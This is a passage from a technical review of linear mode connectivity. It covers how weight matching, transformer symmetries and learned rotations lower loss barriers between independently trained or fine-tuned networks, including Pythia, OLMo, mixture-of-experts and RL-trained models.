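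Lin, Li and Wu (2024), in *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes*, found centers without reordering any neurons. They trained five VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10. The highest loss on the straight lines between them averaged 6.21, compared with 0.005 on paths through a trained center. For ResNet-34, paths through a center reduced this average from 3.28 to 0.010. However, they chose each center to suit the networks it connected and didn't test it on others. This supports a weaker claim than the star-domain conjecture, namely that any small group of solutions has a center, but different groups may need different ones.

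Lin and colleagues' theorem for a simple ReLU network shows why a single center may not be linearly connected to every solution. The network is trained to match a target made of M neurons. In a zero-loss solution, each neuron either copies one target neuron, up to scale, or is switched off. Two solutions are linearly connected only if no neuron copies different targets in the two. A center for k solutions therefore needs, for each target neuron, a position where none of the k solutions copies a different target neuron. With random solutions, a given position meets this condition with probability about 1/M^k, so the required width grows exponentially with k. If M is 4, the bound requires a width of 101 to guarantee a center for two solutions with 99% probability, and about 6,150 for five.

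### Why matching lowers the barrier

Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025) show in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* that matching can leave little or no barrier between two networks without making their weights nearly identical. They matched five pairs of networks in each of several settings. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, the average barrier after matching was only 0.035, but matching reduced the distance between the networks by just 6.6%. For ResNet-20, the barrier was 0.167 and the reduction was 7.0%. Even on MNIST, where the barrier disappeared, the distance shrank by only 20%.

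They also estimated the barriers from the slope and curvature of the loss at the two ends, which should work if the networks are close together. The estimate for VGG-11 was 2.96, more than 80 times the actual barrier. Crisostomi and colleagues' measurements also indicate that matched networks remain far apart. Putting the networks' units in a common order raised the cosine similarity between their weights from about 0.12 to 0.32, which shortens the distance by about 12% if the weight vectors have equal length.

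The explanation uses singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into components. Each component takes the part of the layer's input that lies along one direction, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and outputs the result along one direction. Ito and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds and found that the networks' hidden layers had nearly the same singular values. The networks differed mainly in the directions. Reordering neurons can change these directions but not the singular values.

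Let component i of network A have singular value s_i, output direction u_i and input direction v_i, and let component j of network B have s′_j, u′_j and v′_j. Minimizing the distance between the networks is then the same as maximizing the sum, over all layers and all pairs of components, of

s_i s′_j (u_i · P_ℓu′_j)(v_i · P_{ℓ−1}v′_j),

where P_ℓ reorders layer ℓ. A pair of components with singular values of 10 counts 100 times as much as a pair with singular values of 1. Weight matching therefore brings the strongest components into line first. These largely determine the layer's output, so the averaged network behaves like the originals. The many weak components remain unmatched and keep the weights far apart.

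Activation matching also seems to work by aligning the networks' strong components, but the gradient-based search doesn't. Ito and colleagues found that this search can remove the barrier between two networks without aligning those components, and that weight matching can do better than the search with three or more networks. So some low barriers connect only two networks and depend on an ordering of neurons chosen for that pair. Shared strong components are better evidence for a common basin, because a third network can have them too.

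### Wide networks that ignore each other

Weight matching can't explain the small barriers that Ito and colleagues found between very wide classifiers, because they averaged the networks without reordering neurons. They tested simple networks at 16 times their usual width of 512 neurons per layer. The average accuracy barrier was 0.5 percentage points on MNIST and 2.5 points on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images.

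To see how this differs from matching, follow a signal through the averaged network. Suppose one layer outputs c(z_A + z_B), where z_A and z_B are the outputs of that layer in the two original networks. The next layer's averaged weights turn this into

(c/2)(W_A z_A + W_B z_B + W_A z_B + W_B z_A).

The last two terms are cross terms, in which one network's weights act on the other's signal. If the networks are closely matched, the cross terms add up to about as much as the first two terms, and the signal keeps its size. In the very wide networks, the cross terms are close to zero, so each network's signal passes through its own weights at half strength. The signal therefore shrinks with depth, and the averaged network's scores need rescaling.

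They also considered whether wide networks simply tolerate any change in their weights. When they moved a network in a random direction, as far as the distance to another trained network, its accuracy and loss changed little. But before rescaling, the loss rose along the line to the other network, which general tolerance doesn't explain.

These experiments tested only pairs. The same algebra would apply to three networks if none responded to the others' signals, but their average would have an even weaker output. The three could then share a large region of high accuracy without any reordering, though that region wouldn't be a basin of the unscaled loss.

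### Giving neurons fixed identities

Another way to avoid matching is to design a network whose neurons take the same roles in every run. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) study layers with weights F + D⊙W, where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. F and D are the same in every run, and training changes only W. If F gives each neuron a different set of fixed weights, swapping two neurons' trainable weights generally changes the network's function.

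Earlier work found that such designs sometimes, but not always, make independently trained networks linearly connected without matching. Bürgin and colleagues explain this by how small a neuron's trainable weights can be when it performs each role. Suppose D contains only ones, and the layer needs one neuron with total incoming weights (3, 0) and another with (0, 3). If the neurons' fixed weights are (2, 0) and (0, 2), the assignment with the smallest trainable weights needs (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose squared entries sum to 2. The opposite assignment needs (−2, 3) and (3, −2), whose squared entries sum to 26. Weight decay therefore favors the first assignment in every run.

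Fixing weights works only if those weights affect how the neurons respond to the data. If they point in directions along which the data never vary, both assignments total 18, and the neurons are again interchangeable in practice. Likewise, a neuron cut off from one pixel may recover that pixel's value from neighboring pixels.

When the cost differences are large enough, a whole population of networks could share one order, as strong connectivity requires. But Bürgin and colleagues analyze one layer at a time in a modified architecture, so their theory doesn't show that ordinary networks share an order.

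### What ordinary training runs leave out

Nearly all these experiments use networks trained with the same recipe on the same data, and such networks tend to be alike. Ito and colleagues' ten networks had nearly the same singular values, and Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which most features in matched networks were equivalent. Successfully matching similar networks is unsurprising and is little evidence about networks that solve the task differently. The conjectures also allow rare exceptions, which tests on a handful of networks can easily miss.

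Finding that all ordinary runs share one convex basin could still be misleading. If every run learned to recognize cows by the grass, that basin might contain no intended solution. D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that some matched pairs may use different strategies, but the matching experiments measured only loss and accuracy on ordinary data. A proper test has to start with networks whose strategies are known to differ.

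## Transformers and language models need more than permutations

Such a test on language models first requires a way to match their weights. Most of these models are transformers, and reordering neurons covers only a small part of the changes that leave a transformer's function intact. Verma and Elbayad used permutations alone to match separately trained models that fill in missing words in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024). This lowered the barriers compared with plain averaging but didn't remove them.

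### What a transformer computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of d numbers for each one. These lists form the rows of a table X, known as the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes an update and adds it:

X_{ℓ+1} = X_ℓ + F_ℓ(RMSNorm(X_ℓ)).

RMSNorm divides each row by its root mean square, so all rows end up with the same magnitude. Some updates come from feed-forward layers, which process each token separately with hidden neurons like those of the digit network. Others come from attention heads, which carry information between tokens.

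Each head has four weight matrices. W_Q gives every token a query and W_K gives it a key. The product of one token's query and another's key sets how much the first token takes from the second. W_V and W_O determine what it takes. A layer with several heads adds up their outputs:

Σ_i softmax(XW_{Q,i}(XW_{K,i})ᵀ / √d_h) XW_{V,i}W_{O,i}.

Here d_h is the length of a query, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

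### Changes that preserve the function

In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) describe ways to change this architecture's weights without changing the function the network computes. The simplest is to reorder the heads. Replacing all four matrices of each head i with those of head π(i), for a permutation π, changes only the order of the terms in the sum.

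Inside a head, only the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O affect the output. For any invertible matrices M and N, one can therefore replace the weights with

W_Q′ = W_QM, W_K′ = W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, W_V′ = W_VN, W_O′ = N⁻¹W_O.

An attention head computes the same function if its query weights W_Q become W_QM and its transposed key weights W_Kᵀ become M⁻¹W_Kᵀ, for any invertible matrix M, because M cancels in the product W_QMM⁻¹W_Kᵀ. An invertible matrix N cancels in the same way between the value and output weights, in W_VNN⁻¹W_O. Averaging the weights of two heads without accounting for these changes can ruin the result. For example, if M flips every sign, the new head computes the same function as the old one, but the average of the two has queries and keys of zero, so it gives the same weight to every token it can see.

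The residual stream can be rotated without changing the network's output. If X holds the stream's activations and G is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation that may include a reflection), multiplying X by G doesn't change the length of any row, so RMSNorm(XG) = RMSNorm(X)G. Replacing every matrix W_out that writes to the stream with W_outG rotates the stream, and replacing every matrix W_in that reads from it with GᵀW_in undoes the rotation. All layers must use the same G because they share one stream. Everything written to the stream can also be multiplied by a positive number g, because RMSNorm removes that factor.

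A layer of ReLU neurons isn't symmetric under rotation, because rotating before ReLU can give a different result from rotating after it. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and a quarter turn then gives (0, 1). Making the quarter turn first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged.

In practice, normalization also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ, and a rotation would mix the coordinates up. The gains therefore have to move into the next weight matrix first:

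RMSNorm_γ(X)W = RMSNorm(X) Diag(γ)W.

Many models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts each row's mean. We can move that subtraction into the matrices that write to the residual stream. The converted network computes the same function, but its weights are no longer those of the original architecture. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a straight line between converted LayerNorm networks as a variant of linear mode connectivity.

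Feed-forward neurons can still trade places, as in simpler networks. Many recent language models also have a gate in these layers:

GLU(X) = (φ(XW_gate) ⊙ XW_up)W_down,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. For any invertible diagonal matrix S, replacing W_up with W_upS and W_down with S⁻¹W_down leaves the output unchanged. The gate has to stay as it is, because φ is not linear.

These changes preserve the function a network computes but may affect what it learns with further training. According to *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), no standard optimizer treats all the resulting copies of a transformer equivalently, so training them further can lead to different functions.

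### How rotary encodings restrict attention

The attention formula above takes no account of word order. The original transformer adds a vector for the position to each token's row, which leaves all these changes available. Most recent language models instead use rotary position encodings, which turn each query and key by angles proportional to its position. The score between tokens m and n then depends on

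x_mW_QR_{m−n}W_Kᵀx_nᵀ,

where R_{m−n} is a rotation set by the distance between the tokens. After the query–key change, the middle of this expression is MR_{m−n}M⁻¹. M therefore cancels only if it commutes with the rotation for every distance.

R rotates each pair of coordinates at its own speed. The matrices that commute with R consist of 2×2 blocks with rows (a, −b) and (b, a), which rotate and scale each pair separately. Tran and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the only changes that preserve the function of a rotary attention layer are head reorderings, these blocks and the invertible value–output changes.

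With d_h = 128, rotary encodings reduce the free numbers in M from 16,384 to 128. In many models, several query heads also share one key and one value matrix, so each group has to share a single M and a single N. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) combines the two restrictions and counts 1,024 free numbers in the query–key changes of a layer with 32 heads of size 128 in 8 groups, compared with 524,288 in the older design. The restrictions leave fewer arbitrary differences to undo between two training runs, but also fewer adjustments that a matching method can use to lower a barrier.

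### Learning the rotation from the loss

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, were the first to find straight lines without a barrier between independently trained vision transformers. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. Their method keeps network A fixed and transforms network B:

1. Start with weight matching. Find the rotation G that brings B's residual-stream weights closest to A's, which has an exact solution. Match heads by comparing W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O, and match feed-forward neurons as in simpler networks.
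2. Average A with the transformed B, using a random λ between 0.4 and 0.6, and compute the loss of the result on a batch of training data.
3. Move the transformation a short step in the direction that lowers this loss.
4. Replace each matrix in the transformation with the nearest valid permutation or rotation, and return to step 2.

B computes the same function throughout, because only the transformation changes. Theus and colleagues tested small six-layer ViTs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using four random seeds, and two small GPT-2 models trained on books. The table gives the loss barriers on test data.

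| Matching method | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, with only permutations in the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The improvement came from rotations. Theus and colleagues found that learning hardly changed the permutations from weight matching, and that it rotated the residual stream, mostly by less than 45 degrees, from where weight matching had put it. Learning still needed that starting point. With it, the barrier between the ViTs vanished within one or two passes through the data, but without it a barrier remained after 15.

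*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) also reports a small experiment in which going beyond permutations helped. The barrier between two language models of about 10 million parameters, trained briefly from different seeds, was 1.68. Permutations reduced it to 0.66, and also allowing sign flips, a special case of the orthogonal changes above, reduced it to 0.42.

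### Transforming both networks

Li and Shen scaled this approach up to models with billions of parameters. They fix the order of heads and neurons after weight matching, then learn the continuous changes for both networks at once. Each network m gets its own transformation π_m, made up of a rotation and scale for the residual stream and of invertible matrices inside its heads. The search works as follows:

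1. Apply the current transformations to get π_A(θ_A) and π_B(θ_B).
2. Pick λ at random between 0 and 1, and form λπ_A(θ_A) + (1−λ)π_B(θ_B).
3. Compute the loss of this network on a batch of data.
4. Update both transformations by gradient descent on that loss, and repeat.

An ordinary gradient step would turn a rotation matrix into a matrix that isn't a rotation. To avoid this, they write each rotation as (I + S)(I − S)⁻¹, where Sᵀ = −S, and adjust S instead, since every such S gives a rotation. In two dimensions, S has a single free number s, and the formula rotates the plane by 2 arctan(s), so s = 1 gives a quarter turn. For a general invertible matrix, they multiply a rotation by LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular with positive diagonal entries.

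They used released pairs of models with the same architecture. Most of the language models come from Pythia, a family built for research, and the rest include a pair of OLMo models. The table gives the loss barriers, measured on ImageNet for the ViT and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for the language models. The one-sided column uses Li and Shen's improved version of Theus and colleagues' method. Dashes mark combinations without a reported figure.

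| Pair | No matching | Weight matching | Learned, one-sided | Learned, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | – | – | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | – | – | 1.53 |

Weight matching barely lowers the barrier here, and slightly raises it for two of the Pythia pairs. The learned search still starts from the weight-matching result.

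Transforming both networks doesn't enlarge the set of possible matches. Rotating A by G_A and B by G_B gives the same interpolated functions as leaving A alone and rotating B by G_BG_Aᵀ, and Li and Shen prove the same for the other transformations. The one-sided search could therefore have reached the lower barrier for Pythia-160M, but it stopped at 0.27 because it hadn't found the better match. Any barrier that remains after matching could also be due to the search missing a better match.

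Li and Shen also tested the transformation without some of its parts. Leaving out the value–output changes raised the barrier for Pythia-160M from 0.18 to 0.37, while leaving out the query–key changes kept it at 0.18. For ViT-Base, the barrier rose from 0.82 to 1.17 without the value–output changes and to 0.97 without the query–key changes.

### What a barrier of 0.2 nats means

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. This loss is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so an extra 0.2 nats multiplies perplexity by e^0.2, or about 1.22.

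Two Pythia-1B models each have a perplexity of 17.7 on WikiText. Halfway along the line between them, where their weights are averaged, perplexity is about 1,760 without matching and 22.3 with it. One of the Pythia-410M models, which are less than half the size, also has a perplexity of 22.3. Similarly, the average of the two 6.9B models has a perplexity of 15.7, close to the 15.9 of one of the 1.4B models.

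The stated barrier also understates how uneven the path is. On the matched line for Pythia-1B, perplexity falls from 17.7 to 13.0 over the first tenth, climbs to 22.3 in the middle, falls to 13.1 and returns to 17.6. The dips probably occur because the search tuned the transformations on WikiText, whereas the models were trained on the Pile, a much broader text collection. Between the two low points the loss rises by about 0.53 nats, so Juneja and colleagues' convexity gap is at least that large, more than twice the barrier of 0.23.

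Tests of other abilities show much larger losses. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia-1B answers 83.9% correctly and the matched average 64.4%. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical situations and where guessing would score 50%, accuracy falls from 71.0% to 56.4%. Li and Shen acknowledge that a low barrier on WikiText doesn't imply that the model keeps its other abilities, and suggest that a longer search on more data might preserve more of them.

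For ViT-Large, ImageNet accuracy stays above 69% along the whole matched line, compared with 0.1% in the middle of the unmatched one. But the endpoints reach 85.8% and 83.0%, so accuracy drops by far more than the 2 points Frankle and colleagues would accept. By that standard, these ViTs are not linearly connected, and the language models are connected only if one tolerates a clear loss of quality in the middle.

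### Why Pythia and OLMo might differ

After matching, perplexity on the path between the two OLMo-7B models still rises from about 11 at the ends to 52 in the middle. Size alone can't explain this, since Pythia-6.9B is nearly as large. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialization and the course of training may all contribute. Two 1.8B models, one trained on the Pile and the other on educational web pages, also kept a fairly high barrier of 0.55.

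The Pythia pairs may be unusually easy to match. In each pair, one model trained on the Pile and the other on a version without duplicate documents. According to their Hugging Face model card, the two have the same hyperparameters. They may also have had the same initial weights. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a log of an attempt to retrain one of the models, reports a cosine similarity of about 0.45 between the weights of an early release of the 2.8B pair. Tian and colleagues' image classifiers were this similar only when they had started from the same weights. This is only a hint, and Li and Shen didn't test the 2.8B models. But if the pairs did share their initial weights, the low Pythia barriers would be weaker evidence about independently trained models.

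Better sets of models for this test exist at small sizes. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained one copy of each model because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. *PolyPythias* (2025) later added runs to reach ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Matching models across these seeds would separate the effect of the seed from that of the data.

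Tran and colleagues' experiments on ordinary transformers are less encouraging. They replaced parts of trained networks with random weights, retrained only those parts with different seeds, and matched the resulting networks. When they replaced just the attention layers, the networks were linearly connected. When they replaced the whole network, which amounts to independent training, the networks were linearly connected only on small datasets. On ImageNet and three large text collections, a barrier remained for every head order and seed they tried.

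However, their method compares weights and never uses the interpolation loss. Li and Shen's weight matching also failed on large models, but learned matching then removed most of the barrier. The negative results may therefore mean only that the search missed a better match. Tran and colleagues themselves point out that nobody has a general way to certify that a match is the best possible, which makes it hard to show that two large models are not connected.

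### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models replace a feed-forward layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that decides how much each one contributes for a given token. With n experts, the output is

Σ_i softmax_i(s_1, …, s_n) E_i(x), where s_i = W_ix + b_i.

In the sparse version, the router uses only the k experts with the highest scores. An earlier paper, *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025), works out the symmetries of this design. Reordering the experts leaves the output unchanged if their router weights are reordered in the same way. Adding the same vector to every W_i and the same number to every b_i also leaves it unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Under certain conditions on the weights, the router has no other symmetries, except when k is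 1. These additions change all the scores equally at each point on the interpolation line, so only the order of the experts can affect the barrier.

To match two models, the program first pairs up their experts, either by their router weights or by a summary of their internal weights that doesn't depend on neuron order. It then applies weight matching to the neurons inside each pair. With four experts there are only 24 possible orders, so the researchers could check them all. The order the program chose was usually among the best few, and its barrier was close to the lowest.

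They report low-loss lines in ViTs and GPT-2 models with up to 16 experts per layer, for dense routers, sparse routers, and a design with an expert that is always active. One of the few tests that replaced every feed-forward layer used a two-layer ViT with two experts per layer, trained on MNIST. In that test, matching reduced the barrier from 0.116 to 0.012.

Most of these experiments only weakly test independent training. Tran and colleagues usually put experts into a single layer of an already trained transformer and retrained only that layer, so the two networks shared all their other weights. The paper's main text describes independent initializations for the new layer, but an appendix describes identical ones.

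Sparse routers can also make the loss discontinuous along a line or curve through weight space. A tiny change in the weights can reverse the order of two nearly equal router scores and bring in a different expert, so the network's output can jump. Measurements at 25 points, as in these experiments, could miss a narrow rise in the loss.

### What a learned match can establish

Minimizing the interpolation loss is a legitimate way to show that a good match exists. The transformations preserve both networks' functions exactly, apart from rounding, so a low-loss line between the transformed networks is real regardless of how the search found it. Such a line is weaker evidence that the two networks learned the same things. For Pythia-1B, the rotation of the residual stream has about 2.1 million adjustable numbers, and the value–output changes add about 8.4 million. With that much freedom, the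 search may find a line that suits one pair of models and one text collection without revealing any structure that other models share. Running the same search on models with little in common would help measure how much this freedom contributes to the result.

A good match for one pair does not show that such matches are typical. Li and Shen tested one pair per architecture and size, and Theus and colleagues leave matching three or more transformers to future work. Ito and colleagues' results on image classifiers are a reason for caution, since their gradient-based search could connect two networks without aligning them with a third.

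All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than frontier systems. The largest matched pairs have about 7 billion parameters, and none consists of two mixture-of-experts language models trained separately from scratch. Repeating the test on a frontier model would require two full pretraining runs with the same architecture.

The matching experiments on separately pretrained language models also don't show whether two such models would still match after each was trained with reinforcement learning, because they used base models that had only learned to predict text. Two related papers don't test this either. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) interpolates between fine-tuned versions of one base model, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) interpolates between two checkpoints from reinforcement learning on code.

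## Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint

Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, meaning one saved set of weights, often need no matching. Yao and colleagues point out that linear mode connectivity mostly appears when someone has matched the networks or when the networks share the early part of their training. The second case is more relevant to loopholes because developers usually fine-tune one pretrained model, so training might reach either the intended solution or a loophole solution from the same checkpoint.

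### Why a shared start can replace matching

Copying a network also copies the order of its neurons. If its fortieth neuron responds to fur, so does the fortieth neuron of each copy, and a little more training is unlikely to move that response to a different neuron. Averaging the copies' weights then combines neurons that do the same thing.

In the two-unit network, the barrier shrinks quickly as solutions get closer together. The solutions with a = b lie on a circle, with P at 0° and Q at 90°. On the straight line between two solutions an angle Δ apart, the highest loss is sin⁴(Δ/2), which is 0.25 for P and Q. If two copies of one solution drift until they are 10° apart, the barrier between them is only about 0.00006.

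Frankle and colleagues found that networks trained separately from the same random initial weights mostly end up with a high loss barrier between them. A plausible reason is that untrained neurons have not yet specialized, so the first batches of data help determine which features each neuron learns.

### Splitting a training run

To find out when this changes, Frankle and colleagues split training runs at different stages:

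1. Train a network for k steps and make two copies of it.
2. Train both copies to the end, giving each a different data order and different random alterations to the images.
3. Measure the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the finished copies to find the barrier.
4. Repeat this for many values of k.

For each k, they averaged nine results from three initializations and three data orders. The table shows when the barrier in test error fell below their cutoff of 2 percentage points.

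| Network and data | Split after which the copies are connected | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | before training | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | pass 28 through the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | pass 18 through the data | 20% |

Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which alone could have produced this pattern. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with ResNet-20 and VGG-16, but trained the copies for the full length after every split, returning to the high learning rates (large step sizes) of early training. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so the state of the network at the split matters more than the training time left.

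For these image classifiers, the early part of training determines which linearly connected region the network ends up in. But both copies always trained on the same labeled images, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would stay connected if later training favored a different strategy in each.

### Pretrained and random starts

A pretrained model has trained well past this early stage, though usually on a different task. Neyshabur and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches. Two networks fine-tuned on the same data had no barrier between them, whereas two trained on that data from scratch had one, even when they started from the same random weights.

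The fine-tuned networks were also closer together. On clip art, the distance between two of them was 178, compared with 822 for two networks trained from random weights. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because on the X-rays the two distances were 200 and 255.

Neyshabur and colleagues also compared the features learned by the networks' layers, using a similarity score that doesn't depend on neuron order. For an early block of layers in networks trained on X-rays, the score was 0.82 between two fine-tuned networks and 0.009 between two trained from random weights. The networks trained from random weights had therefore learned different features, not just the same ones in a different order. The fine-tuned pairs also had fewer images that one network classified correctly and the other didn't. A shared checkpoint seems to make networks behave more alike, as well as putting them in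 one basin.

Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, measured how much pretraining a language model needs before its fine-tuned copies are connected by a low-loss path. They pretrained RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in missing words, and saved checkpoints during training. From each checkpoint, they made two copies, added different random noise to each copy's weights, and fine-tuned both on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

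As in the branching experiment, the networks became connectable early. When the two copies started from a checkpoint beyond step 6,250, accuracy no longer dropped on the line between them. At 2,048 pieces of text per step, reaching that point took about 12.8 million pieces, or roughly 5% of the computation used to pretrain the earlier model BERT.

Qin and colleagues also split the MNLI data in half and fine-tuned a copy of T5, another language model, on each half. These copies were linearly connected too, so the connection doesn't depend on both copies memorizing the same examples.

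### Averaging many fine-tuned models

A good average of many models is better evidence for a common basin than connected pairs are, because pairs of solutions can be connected even when the average of a larger group is bad. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on ImageNet 72 times. They chose the learning rate, length of training and other settings at random for each run, then averaged the models' weights.

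They also built a "greedy soup" by starting with the model that did best on held-out data and trying the others in order of accuracy, keeping each one only if the averaged model did no worse on that data. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on five shifted datasets, which include sketches and photos of objects in unusual positions.

| Model | ImageNet | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
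| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second-best single model | 79.89% | 43.87% |
| Average of all 72 | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Combined predictions of all 72 | 81.19% | 50.77% |

On ImageNet, the average of all 72 models was only 0.4 points below the best one, even though their training settings varied. This is consistent with a single basin, which a bad average would have ruled out. The greedy soup is weaker evidence because it leaves out any model that would lower its accuracy, but it is more useful in practice. With ViT-G, a much larger vision transformer, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 90.78% for the best single model to 90.94%.

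The results on shifted data matter more for whether the models use different strategies. The two best single models differ by half a point on ImageNet but by 4 points on the shifted datasets. Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint can therefore perform almost equally well on ordinary data but differ more when the data change.

Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, mapped this region in more detail by fine-tuning CLIP 50 times, changing only the random seed. Each model was about 13.13 units from the average of all 50, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The models' displacements from that average were nearly at right angles to one another, as random displacements in a high-dimensional space would be.

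The averaged model at the center was also more accurate than the fine-tuned models around it. A typical fine-tuned model scored 79.72% on ImageNet and 46.37% on shifted data, while the average scored 80.59% and 48.85%. Jang and colleagues then added random noise to the central weights, scaled layer by layer to imitate the spread of the fine-tuned models. The resulting networks did about as well as fine-tuned ones without any further training. This is consistent with a broad region of low error that has the fine-tuned models near its edge.

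### How fine-tuned models leave the basin

Wortsman and colleagues warn that a high learning rate may move a model into another basin. Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) studied this in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, using ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned a network in the usual way, then repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, saving a copy at the end of each cycle.

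When Sadrtdinov and colleagues used short cycles and low learning rates, the copies hardly differed. Somewhat longer cycles or higher rates made the copies more varied, which improved their combined predictions. With even longer cycles or higher rates, the copies left the region around the pretrained checkpoint and got steadily worse, because they had moved too far to keep the benefits of pretraining.

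There are good solutions outside that region. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of five networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint was 85.7% accurate, compared with 86.8% for five networks fine-tuned from separately pretrained checkpoints. The second ensemble did better because its members were more varied. None of the cyclical schedules matched the second ensemble from a single checkpoint, so moving farther away was not enough to find equally good solutions elsewhere.

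Which weights are trained also matters. Instead of fine-tuning a whole model, developers sometimes add small modules called adapters and train only those. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, adapters had about 2.4% as many trainable weights as full fine-tuning. Accuracy dropped significantly on the line between two sets of adapters that were added to the same pretrained model but started from different random weights, although Garipov and colleagues' method found a good curved path between them.

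Longer training weakened the connection in some of the adapter experiments. Fully fine-tuned copies were still connected after 50,000 steps each, but the connection weakened when one copy trained longer than the other. Juneja and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT models fell into separate clusters, so even full fine-tuning from one checkpoint doesn't guarantee a common basin.

### Fine-tuning on different tasks

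Qin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies on different tasks, one on MNLI and the other on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive. Each copy performed close to chance on the task it hadn't learned, so the two were not solutions to a common task. With more pretraining, the part of the line between them that did well on MNLI and the part that did well on SST-2 moved closer together. After 60,000 pretraining steps, the line no longer contained a model that failed at both tasks.

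A simple calculation suggests why averaging can combine tasks at all. Suppose two copies start at θ₀ and each takes one step of gradient descent, with step size η, on its own loss. They reach θ₀ − η∇L_A and θ₀ − η∇L_B. Their average is

θ₀ − η∇[½(L_A + L_B)],

which is exactly where one step of training on both tasks together would have led. Crisostomi develops this idea for longer training, treating the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, called a task vector, as an approximate gradient. The approximation gets worse as the gradients change along the way, so it favors short fine-tuning with small steps.

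### Models trained by reinforcement learning

In *Enough is as good as a feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B separately on math, coding, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, then merged the models in pairs.

Plain averaging reduced performance on the original tasks by 22% for the supervised models and 17% for the reinforcement learning models. The difference was much larger with TIES, a merging method that discards small weight changes and resolves conflicts between their signs, where the losses were 19% and 7.1%. Under plain averaging, scores fell most on logic puzzles, from 86.2 to 30.8 for the supervised models and from 85.2 to 37.8 for the reinforcement learning models.

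Ren and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the weights much less than supervised fine-tuning did. On math, the size of the change was 0.78 with reinforcement learning and 6.5 with supervised fine-tuning. This is partly because, in reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it already tends to give. When they used supervised training on the model's own accepted answers, the change was 2.36. Reinforcement learning updates also shrink as the model improves, because the rewards for its better and worse answers differ less.

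Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, report nearly the opposite result for models trained on the same kind of task. They averaged publicly available models that different developers had trained with automatically checked answers. Two 7-billion-parameter models scored 72.5% and 80.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The averaged model scored 63.0%, below even the 71.5% of the model both had started from. By contrast, averaging two supervised models that scored 71.5% and 45.5% produced a model that scored 71.9%.

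A midpoint that is worse than both ends looks like a barrier. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the direction of the updates, which were nearly at right angles for any two of their models. Reinforcement learning had left most weights unchanged. But the angle can't be enough to explain the barrier, because Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging image classifiers helped more when their updates were closer to right angles.

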